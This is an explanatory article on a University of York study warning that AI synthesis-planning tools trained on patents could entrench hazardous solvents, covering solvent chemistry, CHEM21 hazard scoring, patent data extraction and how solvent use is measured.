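# The York warning that AI synthesis tools could lock in hazardous solvents

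## What York reported, and the chemistry needed to follow it

In October 2026 the University of York, in England, publicised a study of solvents, the liquids chemists use to run reactions and purify the products. Some solvents are poisonous, catch fire easily or harm the environment. Chemists have therefore drawn up solvent selection guides, which rank solvents by safety, health and environmental criteria. *Tools and techniques for solvent selection* (2016) gives the guides' aim as reducing the use of the most hazardous solvents. But the use of hazardous solvents has barely changed since 1976, according to the university's news release of 27 October, *York study warns AI synthesis tools could lock-in toxic solvent use* (2026). The release also warns that AI tools that learn from the patent literature could make the habit harder to break.

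Helen Sneddon of York and Maarten Dobbelaere of Ghent University, in Belgium, carried out the study, which the journal *Angewandte Chemie International Edition* had recently published. They analysed more than 1.3 million patented reactions from four decades and found that more than 60% of the solvents in the recent reactions were classed as hazardous.

The warning's two authors have different backgrounds. Sneddon was a scientific team director at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline before taking over York's centre for green chemistry (University of York, *New Director for Green Chemistry Centre of Excellence*). Among other work, Sneddon's group helps chemists choose greener conditions for common reactions. The group's web page (University of York, *Professor Helen Sneddon*) describes a problem unrelated to AI: precedent builds up simply because somebody published first, and many default conditions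 never came from a proper comparison of what was available at the time. Dobbelaere writes the kind of software that the warning is about. In *Rxn-INSIGHT*, Dobbelaere, Lengyel and colleagues (2024) presented a program that sorts recorded reactions by type and looks up conditions for new ones, and demonstrated it on 1.8 million reactions from US patents of 1976 to 2016.

York words the warning more strongly in the body of the release than in the headline. It uses "could" in the headline, but writes in the body that "without deliberate intervention" the tools "will systematically favour" the hazardous solvents that dominate their training data. The warning therefore applies to tools that developers train on past reactions and then leave alone, not to tools whose suggestions developers filter or re-rank.

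### What a solvent does

The painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen or Tylenol in North America) is simple enough to make in a school laboratory, and the recipe shows most of what solvents are for. In *PAIN RELIEF*, a practical exercise from Pro-Base, students shake 1.0 gram of solid 4-aminophenol in 9 cubic centimetres of water and add a little over 1 cubic centimetre of liquid acetic anhydride. The solid dissolves within about half a minute, and crude paracetamol starts to appear as a new solid within a couple of minutes. The acetic anhydride has transferred a small fragment, the acetyl group, to the nitrogen atom of the 4-aminophenol, leaving acetic acid.

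The reaction depends on the water, although the water ends up in neither product. Molecules react only when they meet, and a liquid lets them mix, whereas dry powders touch only at their surfaces. The liquid also spreads heat evenly. Paracetamol dissolves poorly in cold water, so it comes out as a solid that the student can filter off. The solvent can also change which product forms. Without water, the main product of this reaction can be a molecule with two acetyl groups instead of one.

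Purification also requires solvent. The usual method for a solid is recrystallisation, which the University of Waterloo's *Synthesis of Tylenol ® (Acetaminophen)* explains for first-time students. The student dissolves the crude solid in as little hot solvent as possible, cools the solution, and collects the crystals, while most of the impurities stay dissolved in the cold liquid. A smaller-scale version of the exercise uses extraction. The student adds ethyl acetate, which hardly mixes with water and floats on top of it, then draws off this upper layer after the paracetamol has moved into it. To check purity, the student lets a mixture of ethyl acetate and cyclohexane rise up a coated plate, carrying different compounds to different heights.

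Solvent quantities are larger than a newcomer might expect. Pro-Base's recipe uses 9 cubic centimetres of water for the reaction, about 15 to recrystallise the product and 5 to wash the crystals. One gram of 4-aminophenol can yield at most about 1.4 grams of paracetamol, so the water weighs about twenty times as much as the product. That hardly matters with water, but it matters a good deal with dichloromethane or N,N-dimethylformamide (DMF), which drug chemists use heavily because many of their starting materials dissolve badly in water or react with it.

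A chemist can often run the same reaction in more than one solvent, because the solvent only has to dissolve enough of the ingredients, stay liquid at the working temperature, not react with the reagents and be removable at the end. Several liquids may meet those requirements. In *Evaluation of alternative solvents in common amide coupling reactions*, MacMillan, Murray, Sneddon and colleagues (2013) tested a range of replacements for dichloromethane and DMF in forming amide bonds, the type of bond formed in making paracetamol. Amide formation is the most common reaction in medicinal chemistry, they note, so changing the solvent there would matter more than changing it almost anywhere else. A later paper, *Cyrene as a bio-based solvent for HATU mediated amide coupling*, reports that Cyrene, a solvent made from plant material, could replace DMF in 25 examples, with yields of 63% to 100%.

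The freedom to choose a solvent is limited because a solvent can speed up, slow down or stop a reaction. Dobbelaere and colleagues caution that even a solvent that is common for one type of reaction may fail in a particular variant. To find out whether a safer solvent would have worked in a given reaction, someone ultimately has to test it.

### Three jobs for the software

A synthesis-planning tool is software that proposes how to make a molecule. Chemists have written such programs since the 1960s, at first by encoding rules by hand. Most newer tools instead fit statistical models to large collections of recorded reactions. *ASKCOS* (Tu, Choure and colleagues, 2025) describes one that anyone may download and adapt. Its developers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, have worked on it since 2016, and chemists at dozens of pharmaceutical and chemical companies have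 used it. Researchers usually divide the field into three jobs, and this tool does all three.

**Finding a route.** The chemist enters the molecule she wants to make, and the program works backwards from it. For paracetamol, it would look for a bond that a known reaction could have formed, choose the amide bond, and propose 4-aminophenol and acetic anhydride as the ingredients. It would then check a catalogue, and if both were for sale, the search would end. If 4-aminophenol weren't for sale, the program would repeat the procedure on that molecule and might work back to phenol, which is simpler and cheaper. The number of possible routes grows quickly for larger molecules. When Tu and colleagues asked for ways to make cenobamate, an epilepsy drug, the program returned 200 routes, its default maximum.

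To predict a reaction's product, the program works forwards from the ingredients. 4-aminophenol has two places where an acetyl group could attach, the nitrogen atom and the oxygen atom, and a useful tool should rank attachment at the nitrogen first. ASKCOS gives each candidate product a probability. In one worked example, the top candidate received 0.97 and the second 0.03, but the developers advise chemists to read these figures only qualitatively. Chemists mostly use this function to rule out steps that seem plausible but would fail in the lab.

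**Proposing conditions.** To carry out a route, a chemist needs the ingredients, a solvent, a temperature and, for many reactions, a catalyst or other additives. The condition recommender is the part of the tool that proposes everything except the ingredients. Unlike the other two tasks, this one seldom has a single right answer. For example, Pro-Base's students make paracetamol in water without heating the mixture, whereas the University of Waterloo's *Experimental Procedure* has students heat it, also in water, in a bath at about 85 °C. Both recipes work. Records of past reactions usually include only the conditions the chemist used, not others that would have worked. Dobbelaere and colleagues call condition prediction a missing link in automated synthesis, because human chemists still have to step in.

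York's warning concerns this last job. The choice of route matters indirectly, since every extra step needs its own solvent, but the condition recommender names the specific solvent. It proposes solvents for the reaction and mostly does not cover recrystallisation or chromatography. ASKCOS has a separate module to help with solubility, and Tu and colleagues concede that a robust way to assess what purification a route will need "remains elusive". In the paracetamol exercise, purification used more than twice as much water as the reaction did. Even a recommender that never proposed a hazardous solvent would leave much of a laboratory's solvent use unchanged.

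### The warning as an argument

Getting from a count of old patents to a prediction about future chemistry takes several steps, and they can fail separately. Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

1. Hazardous solvents dominate the patent record.
2. Synthesis-planning tools learn from that record.
3. The tools repeat its choices of solvent, or exaggerate them.
4. Chemists follow the tools' suggestions.
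5. The results of those experiments enter the data that train later tools.
6. Safer solvents were available and would have done the job.

Premises 1 to 3 establish only what the tools suggest. Premise 4 adds that chemists use those suggestions in the laboratory. Premise 5 adds a feedback loop, in which each generation of tools shapes the data for the next. Without it, the tools might still prolong the old habit, but the effect would not compound. Premise 6 is needed to call the outcome a mistake, because a tool that proposes a hazardous solvent is giving good advice when no safer one works.

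Sneddon and Dobbelaere measured premise 1. The rest of the argument is inference from that measurement, with varying support from elsewhere.

Premise 2 is the safest of the inferences, because developers publish what they train on. But the route-finding models in ASKCOS learn from commercial databases such as Reaxys as well as US patents, so a count of solvents in patents may cover only part of their training data.

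In its release, the University of York presents premise 3 as a consequence of premise 2: the tools learn from this literature, so they will favour its solvents. That is plausible, and people who build the tools have written much the same. Dobbelaere and colleagues observed in 2024 that neural networks for predicting conditions tend to capture trends in the literature and do not propose new and better conditions. Tu and colleagues allow that their models "may recapitulate popular patterns". Neither remark is a count of the solvents that a tool suggests, however, and the premise could mean that tools reproduce the literature's share of hazardous solvents or that they increase it. If 60 of every 100 recorded reactions use a hazardous solvent, a tool that suggests such a solvent for 60 of every 100 reactions reproduces the record, while one that does so for 80 amplifies it. The second tool would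 make matters worse even if every chemist had previously copied the literature by hand.

Many chemists do copy the literature by hand, which complicates premise 4. Dobbelaere and colleagues say most still find conditions by searching the literature for similar reactions. The tools therefore have to be compared with that habit, not with a chemist who weighs every solvent afresh. ASKCOS's developers intend it to assist experts, not replace them, and they recommend checking its proposals against published work. That advice is sensible for most errors but nearly useless for catching a hazardous solvent, because the literature contains plenty of precedent for using one.

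It is uncertain how much checking chemists will do. Chemistry World's *LLMs could rewrite how AIs predict reactions and plan syntheses*, a report on the chemistry language model Chemma, quotes a warning that scientists should not become dependent on such models "unthinkingly". Some projects already leave much less for a chemist to check. According to *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, the two companies invented and confirmed a new chemical process "near-autonomously" in 31 days.

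Premise 5 is a forecast that depends on which data later developers use. The open collection of US patent reactions that Dobbelaere and colleagues analysed in 2024 stops at 2016, so what chemists do today cannot affect a model trained only on that collection. The feedback loop would require newer databases or companies' own records. Companies can already use their own records, because Tu and colleagues built ASKCOS to let them retrain most of its route-finding models on their internal laboratory notebooks.

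On premise 6, nobody disputes that alternative solvents exist in general. The University of York's *Plug and play* (2026) announces an interactive selection guide that covers 365 solvents. But such a list doesn't show whether any of them would have worked in a given patented reaction, and a patent records only the solvent used, not the others that could have been. The experiments with amide bonds are better evidence, but only for one family of reactions. If Sneddon's group is right that many defaults were never properly optimised, alternatives should work in many other reactions too.

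## What makes a solvent hazardous

York's figure of more than 60% depends on which solvents count as hazardous. Regulators use the word narrowly. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals* defines a chemical's hazard as its built-in capacity to do harm, whether by interfering with the workings of a living body or by burning, exploding or corroding. Risk also depends on exposure, meaning how a person or other organism comes into contact with the chemical, and at what concentration. The agency summarizes this as hazard times exposure equals risk. A sealed bottle of dichloromethane therefore poses much less risk than an open one, though both are equally hazardous.

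Dichloromethane, also called methylene chloride, is a suspected carcinogen, but the amount that people breathe varies enormously depending on where it is used. In its *Final Risk Evaluation for Methylene Chloride* (2020), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated exposure in many workplaces. In one of them, workers clean greasy metal parts in an open-topped tank of heated solvent, moving the parts in and out of the vapour by hand. Chillers along the sides of the tank hold back only some of the vapour. EPA modelled a typical worker's exposure at about 170 milligrams per cubic metre of air, averaged over eight hours, and a bad case at about 740. EPA compared these figures with a legal limit of 87.

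Chemists usually handle dichloromethane in a fume hood, a ventilated cabinet that draws vapour away from the person working at it. In 76 measurements from laboratories, typical exposure was 6 milligrams per cubic metre, nearly thirty times lower than at the tank. The comparison is rough because EPA modelled the exposure at the tank, and the laboratory measurements do not separate work in a hood from work outside one. Exposure also depends on the task. One laboratory worker spent almost two hours transferring dichloromethane into soil samples, in air that contained about 10 milligrams per cubic metre. Another spent 24 minutes collecting waste chemicals and tipping them into a store, in air that contained 1,000 milligrams per cubic metre.

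Patents list the solvent used but not how much of it the chemist breathed in. Counting solvents in patents therefore measures hazard but not risk, which also depends on exposure. Before counting, someone has to decide which solvents are hazardous enough to include.

### How the CHEM21 guide ranks a solvent

Several large drug companies drew up their own solvent selection guides, which were not always consistent with each other. CHEM21, a European partnership of six drug companies, ten universities and some smaller firms, set out to merge them. *CHEM21 selection guide of classical- and less classical-solvents* (Prat, Wells and colleagues, 2015) was the result. Sneddon was one of its seven authors.

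The guide has four tiers. Chemists should try "recommended" solvents first. They can use "problematic" ones in the laboratory, but a factory would need special measures or a lot of energy to handle them. "Hazardous" solvents are very hard to use on a large scale, and replacing them is a priority while a company develops its manufacturing process. Only "highly hazardous" solvents should stay out of the laboratory. So a chemist who runs a small reaction in a "hazardous" solvent isn't breaking the guide's advice, although the choice may cause problems for whoever has to make the product by the tonne.

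To place a solvent in a tier, Prat and colleagues give it three scores from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst.

The safety score mostly measures fire risk. It starts from the flash point, the lowest temperature at which a flame can ignite the liquid's vapour. A solvent with a flash point above 60 °C scores 1, one with a flash point below −20 °C scores 7, and those in between score 3, 4 or 5. The solvent gets another point for each of three further dangers: igniting without a flame below 200 °C, building up static electricity, and forming explosive peroxides. Diethyl ether has all three and a flash point of −45 °C, so it scores 10.

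The health score is based on the solvent's most serious health warning under the international labelling system for chemicals. Eye irritation scores 2, a suspicion of causing cancer scores 6, and stronger evidence of causing cancer scores 9. A solvent that boils below 85 °C gets one more point because people inhale volatile liquids more easily, so the score slightly reflects exposure as well as hazard.

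A solvent's environment score is the highest it receives for boiling point, toxicity to aquatic life or damage to the ozone layer. A solvent with a low boiling point escapes into the air, and one with a high boiling point takes a lot of energy to recover. A boiling point of 70 to 139 °C is best and scores 3. One of 50 to 69 °C or 140 to 200 °C scores 5, and one below 50 °C or above 200 °C scores 7. Toxicity to aquatic life can also score 5 or 7, and damage to the ozone layer scores 10.

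A simple rule then turns the three scores into a provisional tier. In ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *The CHEM21 Solvent Selection Guide*, an online version from an industry group within the American Chemical Society, it runs as follows:

- One score of 8 or more: hazardous.
- Two scores of 7 or more: hazardous.
- One score of 7: problematic.
- Two scores from 4 to 6: problematic.
- Anything else: recommended.

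When several lines apply, the strictest one determines the result. Prat and colleagues chose this rule over adding up the scores because a good total could hide one serious danger. The rule cannot identify highly hazardous solvents, because Prat and colleagues regard a ban as a decision for each institution.

Here is how the rule works for dichloromethane, tetrahydrofuran (THF, another common laboratory solvent) and ethyl acetate, which students used to extract paracetamol:

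| Solvent | Safety | Health | Environment | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dichloromethane | 1 | 7 | 7 | Hazardous |
| THF | 6 | 7 | 5 | Problematic |
| Ethyl acetate | 5 | 3 | 3 | Recommended |

Dichloromethane has no flash point, so it gets the best possible safety score. As a suspected carcinogen it gets 6 for health, plus 1 because it boils at 40 °C. That boiling point also gives it 7 for the environment, and two scores of 7 make it hazardous. THF is also a suspected carcinogen and boils below 85 °C, so it also scores 7 for health. It catches fire far more easily than dichloromethane, but its boiling point of 66 °C gives it only 5 for the environment, and a single 7 makes it problematic. Ethyl acetate also catches fire easily, but it only irritates the eyes, and its boiling point of 77 °C is favorable. It has only one middling score, so it is still classed as recommended.

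The gap between dichloromethane and THF is smaller than the tier names suggest. If dichloromethane boiled 10 °C higher but was otherwise the same, its environment score would fall to 5 and the rule would classify it as problematic. The rule already classifies chloroform, a close chemical relative that boils at 61 °C, as problematic.

The provisional tiers matched the companies' existing consensus for 29 of the 36 solvents that had one. The CHEM21 team then reviewed the list by hand. They all agreed that chloroform was in the wrong tier and moved it to highly hazardous. Pyridine had come out as recommended because its official warnings are mild, but the team moved it to hazardous because authorities allow only a few parts per million of it in workplace air. They moved methanol from problematic to recommended because, despite its alarming warnings, its exposure limits are fairly high and it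 takes little energy to make. They downgraded cyclohexanone partly because its manufacture starts from benzene, and partly to steer chemists towards other solvents in the same family.

These judgements are reasonable, but someone who applies only the formula will get different answers. *Closing the Loop for Epoxy Composites*, a 2026 review of ways to recycle carbon-fibre materials, scores methanol by CHEM21's criteria and lists it as problematic. Someone who uses the adjusted ranking can also cite CHEM21 correctly and put methanol in a different tier. The laboratory notebook software described in *AI4Green* (Boobier, Davies and colleagues, 2023) uses all four tiers, which exist only after the manual adjustment.

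### Solvents that are hard to rank

Diethyl ether is in the highly hazardous tier because it catches fire easily. It is not very poisonous, and its health score of 3 is the same as ethyl acetate's. Benzene, which causes cancer, is in the same tier as diethyl ether. The two therefore count equally in a tally of hazardous solvents, though a laboratory would protect its staff from them in different ways.

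Acetone also catches fire easily, with a flash point of −18 °C, yet the CHEM21 team recommends it. Prat and colleagues concede that their safety scores may look too low, but explain that drug factories keep solvents in closed equipment, under nitrogen, with every metal part earthed against sparks. They advise scoring the flash point more severely for work in the open air, such as painting or paint stripping. Acetone's tier therefore depends partly on how drug factories handle solvents.

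A plant origin doesn't make a solvent safe. Tetrahydrofurfuryl alcohol, which can be made from woody plant material, is in CHEM21's hazardous tier because it can harm an unborn child. Cyrene, a plant-based substitute for DMF, does much better, scoring 1 for safety and 2 for health. But it boils at 203 °C, which gives it 7 for the environment and makes it problematic. If it boiled three degrees lower, it would be in the recommended tier. Prat and colleagues also give any solvent without full safety data at least 5 for both health and environment, which is enough to make it problematic, so some newer bio-based solvents may be in that tier only because their testing is incomplete.

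CHEM21's scores also leave out the energy used and pollution caused in making a solvent. Prat and colleagues wanted to include these, but the member companies' figures differed too much. Psillakis, Mondello and colleagues do include them in GreenSOL, a guide to 58 solvents for laboratories that analyse samples. GreenSOL scores each solvent separately for production, laboratory use and disposal. Strachan (2026), in *The Secret Life of a Solvent*, interviewed Elia Psillakis, of the Technical University of Crete, about the results. Hexane, an oil product that CHEM21 ranks as hazardous, did badly on laboratory use but very well on production, because industry has had a long time to make the process efficient. Psillakis now doubts that plant-based versions of such well-optimised solvents are always greener, especially ethanol from crops, which competes with food for land.

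The guides disagree on dichloromethane. When the CHEM21 team first compared the companies' guides, 17 of the 51 solvents, including dichloromethane, had no clear ranking. *Solvents and sustainable chemistry* reproduces that early comparison, which needed in-between classes such as "problematic or hazardous". Dichloromethane doesn't burn, so its rank depends on how much a company worries about fire compared with health and emissions. Guides can also disagree because of new evidence. The companies' consensus was to recommend sulfolane, but the CHEM21 team ranked it as hazardous after a study in rats suggested that it could harm an unborn child.

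The rankings are not arbitrary. *A tool for identifying green solvents for printed electronics* cites reviews that found the guides' overall rankings much the same, even though they weight each property differently. That fits the CHEM21 comparison, in which two-thirds of the solvents had a clear place. But the disputed third includes one of the solvents that drug chemists use most.

### What happens when the boundary moves

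In an imaginary set of 100 reactions, 30 use dichloromethane, 20 THF, 15 DMF, 15 ethyl acetate, 10 methanol and 10 toluene. DMF scores 9 for health, so it is hazardous under any interpretation of CHEM21. Counting it with dichloromethane brings the hazardous share to 45%.

Without the rule that two scores of 7 make a solvent hazardous, dichloromethane would drop into the problematic tier and the hazardous share would fall to 15%. If a single 7 were enough, THF and methanol would count as well, and the share would rise to 75%. All three rules are defensible, and the laboratory work is the same under each. The share of hazardous solvents in the CHEM21 guide also depends on the cutoff. Of the 53 common solvents it lists, 22 (42%) are hazardous or highly hazardous, and adding the 17 problematic ones would raise the share to 74%.

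A share such as York's 60% therefore means little without knowing which solvent guide was used and where the cutoff for hazardous was set. A trend over time is more reliable because the same cutoff applies to every year, but a flat trend could still hide some real progress. For example, replacing carbon tetrachloride, which is highly hazardous and damages the ozone layer, with dichloromethane is an improvement, but a count that combines the two lowest tiers wouldn't show it. Industry has made many changes of this sort. *The green solvent* (Winterton, 2021) names benzene, carbon disulfide and carbon tetrachloride as solvents that industry adopted and later replaced, and adds that industry now uses much less diethyl ether and hexane.

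Conversely, a chemist who replaces dichloromethane with THF lowers the hazardous share, even though both solvents carry the same cancer warning and THF is flammable.

### York's guide to 365 solvents

Two weeks before it publicised the patent study, the University of York announced a guide that tries to avoid the limits of fixed tiers. James Sherwood built it with Avtar Matharu, his colleague at York's centre for green chemistry. The university says the "one-size-fits-all hazard rankings" in existing guides may not reflect the actual risk in a particular process. Users of the new guide describe what they plan to do instead of looking up a tier.

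*Expansion of a paints and coatings solvent guide* partly accounts for exposure, but it ranks solvents the same way for every paint shop. It gives each solvent one score for toxicity and another for how readily people will inhale a harmful amount, then takes the square root of their product. The second score depends on how fast the solvent evaporates, divided by the concentration that authorities allow in workplace air.

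Sherwood's web tool, SSbD SSG, assesses a solvent's hazard according to who is using it. According to its *Sources and methods*, the tool estimates a worker's exposure to the solvent and compares it with the workplace limit. EPA's figures for dichloromethane show why this is useful. Exposure at the open tank was about twice the limit, but typical exposure in a laboratory was about 7% of it. CHEM21 gives dichloromethane the same tier in both settings.

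The tool also estimates a solvent's effect on the climate and its use of fresh water, which CHEM21 leaves out. Its most unusual feature is that it predicts conversion, the share of the starting material that reacts in a given time. Every other guide described here can recommend a solvent in which the reaction would barely run. A chemist who can see conversion next to risk can tell how much conversion she would give up by choosing a safer solvent.

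However, the prediction requires someone to already know how the choice of solvent affects the speed of that reaction. Sherwood supplies this data for some preset reactions, but old patents rarely contain it, so the tool can't show which of their reactions would have worked in a safer solvent. Some of the tool's solvent data are also predictions, and it ignores the hazards of the other chemicals in the reaction.

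Fixed tiers will probably remain in use because anyone with a list of solvent names can apply them to a million reactions in an afternoon, whereas estimating risk requires details of each process that hardly any published records include.

### The trouble with "green"

Chemists often call the solvents they would prefer to use "green", and Winterton objects that they frequently do so on little evidence. Researchers who make plastic solar cells, for example, have called xylenes, THF and chlorobenzene green, though CHEM21 ranks all three as problematic. Winterton quotes one paper that explicitly uses "green" only in comparison with traditional halogenated solvents, such as dichloromethane and chloroform. By that standard, THF can be called green even though it is a suspected carcinogen and forms explosive peroxides.

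A comparative use of the word is defensible if the writer names both solvents and the property that improved. Even then, a solvent that is better in one respect may be worse in another. Laboratories often replace hexane with heptane, which is less harmful to health, but Psillakis points out that heptane still catches fire easily and is more dangerous to aquatic life. Water, which usually ranks best in solvent guides, got perfect scores in GreenSOL for production and laboratory use but only a moderate one for waste. Even that score may be too high, because the guides assess pure water, and laboratory wastewater usually contains other chemicals that a treatment plant may have difficulty removing.

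Psillakis calls the perfectly green solvent a myth and argues that "a green solvent is the one you do not use". On this view, the largest gains come from using less of any solvent. According to Prat and colleagues, solvents make up at least half of the material used to make a drug, so there is plenty to save. A tally of solvent names does not measure these savings, because a chemist who halves the dichloromethane in a reaction still adds one to the hazardous count.

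## What four decades of patents show about solvent use

The University of York's count of more than 1.3 million patented reactions put the recent share of hazardous solvents above 60%. Sneddon and Dobbelaere also found that the share of recommended solvents was small throughout the four decades. These figures come from the university's news release, not the journal paper, and they are enough to convey the size of the result but not to check it.

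The reactions very probably came from the open collection of US patent reactions that Dobbelaere and colleagues analysed in 2024, because that collection runs from 1976 to 2016 and the count also starts in 1976 and spans four decades. The collection holds 1.8 million reactions, but researchers usually remove duplicates and incomplete records before counting, which would explain why the count is smaller. The solvent guide was probably CHEM21, because Sneddon helped to write it and its best tier is called "recommended".

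### How a patent becomes data

Software extracted these reactions from the text of the patents. Patents are suitable for this because the law makes applicants publish worked examples of their inventions, whereas legal and contractual restrictions stop researchers from mining most journal articles. *Mining chemical information from open patents* (Jessop, Adams and Murray-Rust, 2011) describes PatentEye, a prototype that extracted reactions from European patents. PatentEye is closely related to the software behind the US collection. Lowe, who compiled that collection, had worked with Murray-Rust on the component of PatentEye that turns chemical names into structures.

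A patent can run to several hundred pages, much of it legal claims and generic formulas, so PatentEye first had to find the passages that describe an experiment. Jessop and colleagues sorted several hundred paragraphs by hand and trained a simple statistical classifier on half of them. On the other half, it correctly classified 96.6% of the experimental paragraphs and 89.9% of the non-experimental ones.

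The next step relied on the standard way chemists write up experiments, naming a substance and then giving its quantity in brackets. In a phrase such as "4-aminophenol (1.0 g) in water (9 ml)", the program could identify the ingredient by its weight and the solvent by its volume and the word "in". It took the product from the passage's heading.

Jessop and colleagues ran the program on 667 patents from ten weeks of 2009. It identified 26,287 passages and extracted a reaction from 4,444 of them, about one in six. The others failed for reasons such as an unclear product or a recipe that ran over several paragraphs. When the team checked 100 of the extracted reactions by hand, they found that four were not single reactions. The program had identified the right product in 88 of the other 96.

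It did worse on the substances added to each reaction, including solvents. It listed 320 substances, of which 249 were right, a precision of 78%. The passages contained 388, so it found 64% of them. The test was stricter than a count of solvents requires, because an entry counted as right only if both the name and the amount matched, and a solvent count needs only the name. Even a stray full stop after "g" could make an amount count as wrong.

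Solvent names are also fairly easy to find. In a separate project, the same group counted only solvents, and almost everything the software picked out was one, though nobody measured how many it missed. Drawn molecules are much harder to identify. PatentEye's image reader got 34% of a sample right, and AI tools now reach up to 78%, according to Umeå University's *Can AI help authorities identify hazardous chemicals earlier?* (2026). That improvement hardly affects a count like York's, because chemists draw their products but write out the names of their solvents.

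To make the records easy to process, researchers then write each reaction as a line of text. Dobbelaere and colleagues converted the US collection into a notation called reaction SMILES, in which the paracetamol recipe looks like this:

`Nc1ccc(O)cc1.CC(=O)OC(C)=O>O>CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`

Letters stand for atoms, and a full stop separates two molecules. The two arrowheads divide the ingredients on the left from the product on the right. The O between the arrowheads is water, because the notation leaves out most hydrogen atoms. The acetic acid that the reaction also produces is missing. These records often omit by-products, which doesn't affect a count of solvents.

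The space between the arrowheads causes more trouble because it can hold a catalyst, a base and a solvent with no label on any of them. Jessop and colleagues followed chemists' loose everyday usage and called all of these "reagents". Anyone counting solvents has to pick them out, usually by checking each molecule against a list of known solvents.

A list works well for dichloromethane, which chemists seldom use except as a solvent, but badly for pyridine. A chemist may run a reaction in pyridine or add a few drops of it as a base to a reaction in another liquid, and a list would count both as uses of a hazardous solvent. Water and methanol can produce the opposite error, because a list would count them as recommended solvents even when they are ingredients that end up in the product. These errors partly cancel and affect only a minority of solvents, so they are unlikely to account for a figure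 as high as 60%.

The records often leave out solvents used in the work-up, the washing and purifying that follow a reaction, because PatentEye recognised substances by their amounts and chemists often give none for these steps. Jessop and colleagues quote a typical passage in which the chemist dilutes the mixture with ethyl acetate, adds methanol to precipitate a solid, and later washes the product with diethyl ether, without giving any volumes. CHEM21 recommends ethyl acetate and methanol but ranks diethyl ether as highly hazardous. It is therefore hard to judge whether leaving out the work-up makes solvent use in the patents look more or less hazardous than it was in the laboratory.

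A company that makes a hundred variants of a molecule may also write out only one recipe in full in its patent and note that it made the others the same way. Software at PatentEye's stage mostly couldn't follow such references, so it could count the hundred experiments as one. Companies also often reprint the same examples in related patents, so one experiment can count several times. How often a recipe appears in the collection is therefore only loosely related to how often anyone used it.

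### How recent the recent reactions are

If York's study used the US collection, its newest reactions come from patents from 2016, ten years before the university publicised the result. Jessop and colleagues point out that nobody can be sure how a patent's many dates relate to the date of the experiment, but that publication comes long after the synthesis. A reaction in a 2016 patent may well date from 2012 or earlier.

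The CHEM21 guide appeared in 2015, so the flat trend in the patents can't show whether it changed chemists' habits. The patents are a fairer test of the earlier guides that drug companies wrote for their own staff. Those guides became more detailed over time, with an analysis of each solvent's whole life cycle by 2005 and at least 11 criteria in Sanofi's 2013 guide (Eastman et al., 2015). If the share of hazardous solvents stayed level through those years, the company guides did little to change what chemists wrote in patents.

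Random variation is a minor concern for the yearly percentages. Patents from 2016 contain about 5% of the 1.8 million reactions, or roughly 90,000. Even a year with a tenth as many would have 9,000, plenty for a stable percentage.

The age of the data is less of a problem for the warning about AI, because tools that train on the US collection learn from the same old reactions. But the claim that hazardous solvent use has barely changed since 1976 is about what people do, so it needs other evidence for the past ten years. Someone could extend the count, since Jessop and colleagues saw no technical reason why a program shouldn't collect and process new patents every week.

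### Reactions, mentions and litres

"Use" of a solvent can mean at least three things: the share of reactions that involve it, its share of all solvent mentions, or the volume chemists use. The first two differ because many reactions involve more than one solvent.

An invented example shows how far these can diverge. In its first year, a company runs ten reactions, six in dichloromethane and four in ethyl acetate. Nine are laboratory reactions that each use 0.1 litres of solvent, and the other is a pilot batch in 100 litres of dichloromethane.

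In the second year, the company again runs ten reactions but moves the pilot batch to ethyl acetate. Two laboratory-scale reactions also use ethyl acetate. The other seven use a mixture of dichloromethane and methanol, with a tenth of a litre of each.

| Measure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions with dichloromethane | 6 of 10 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Dichloromethane's share of solvent mentions | 6 of 10 (60%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
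| Litres of dichloromethane | 100.5 | 0.7 |

The company has become slightly worse by the first measure and a good deal better by the second, although part of that improvement comes from adding methanol to reactions that still contain dichloromethane. It has almost solved its problem by the third. Without the methanol, the first two measures would both have risen to 70% while the volume fell by more than 99%.

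York's headline figure is a share of solvents, so it corresponds to the second row. The figure gives a five-millilitre experiment the same weight as a thousand-litre batch.

Companies have cut the volume of hazardous solvents they use in ways that a count of solvent names in patents could easily miss. *A case study in green chemistry* (2022) describes an industrial research department of about 300 chemists that halved its use of seven hazardous solvents in two years. Its patents would show only the part of that reduction that came from replacing solvents, and only years later.

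Counting mentions is the right way to assess what an AI tool learns, though, because its training data contain one record per reaction and don't show which recipes a factory later ran by the tonne.

### Other counts of solvent use

In 2010, before the York study, Jessop's group recruited volunteers for the Green Chain Reaction, a one-month project that also tried to find out from patents whether chemistry was getting greener. Each volunteer ran software on a week's worth of European patents, and together they processed about 100,000 patents from roughly a decade.

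The two most common solvents, THF and dichloromethane, were about as frequent at the end as at the beginning, though the organisers had hoped to find a large change. The count was rough because the volunteers had no time to merge different names for the same solvent. Dichloromethane and its formula, CH₂Cl₂, remained separate entries. Jessop and colleagues also caution that the delay before publication probably hid the latest changes. The result agrees with York's, but it isn't fully independent, because companies often patent the same invention in Europe and the United States.

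Journal papers from drug discovery are a better check, since they reach print sooner and other people choose what goes into them. *Rethinking Chlorine* reports that Jordan and colleagues counted 3,282 reactions in 129 studies from the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry* for 2009. Chlorinated solvents made up 19% of the solvents, and dichloromethane alone made up 18%. By 2019, the chlorinated share had fallen by only 1%. This extends the flat trend three years beyond the end of the US patent collection, at least for chlorinated solvents.

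If patents resemble the papers in this count, chlorinated solvents make up about 19 of York's 60 percentage points, leaving 41 for other solvents. DMF, dioxane and a few others in CHEM21's two worst tiers would account for some of the 41, but probably not all. The 60% total would be much easier to reach if the study also counted problematic solvents such as THF. Hazardous solvents may also be more common in patents than in journal papers.

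*Xylose Acetals*, a paper on new plant-based solvents, cites an analysis by the agricultural chemicals company Syngenta for 2018–2019, in which dichloromethane, THF, methanol, DMF, toluene and similar solvents appeared in about 60% of all reactions performed. The match with York's 60% is a coincidence and doesn't confirm it. York's figure is a share of solvents rather than reactions, and Syngenta's list includes solvents outside CHEM21's hazardous tiers, such as THF and methanol.

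Process chemists adapt laboratory recipes to work at the scale of kilograms or tonnes, and they publish much of their work in the journal *Organic Process Research & Development*. Ashcroft, Dunn, Hayler and Wells surveyed its papers from 1997 to 2012, apparently sampling six of those years. A 2015 blog post, *OPRD solvent survey*, puts the sample at 388 publications and reports that use of chlorinated solvents was declining, but that chemists continued to use environmentally troublesome solvents overall.

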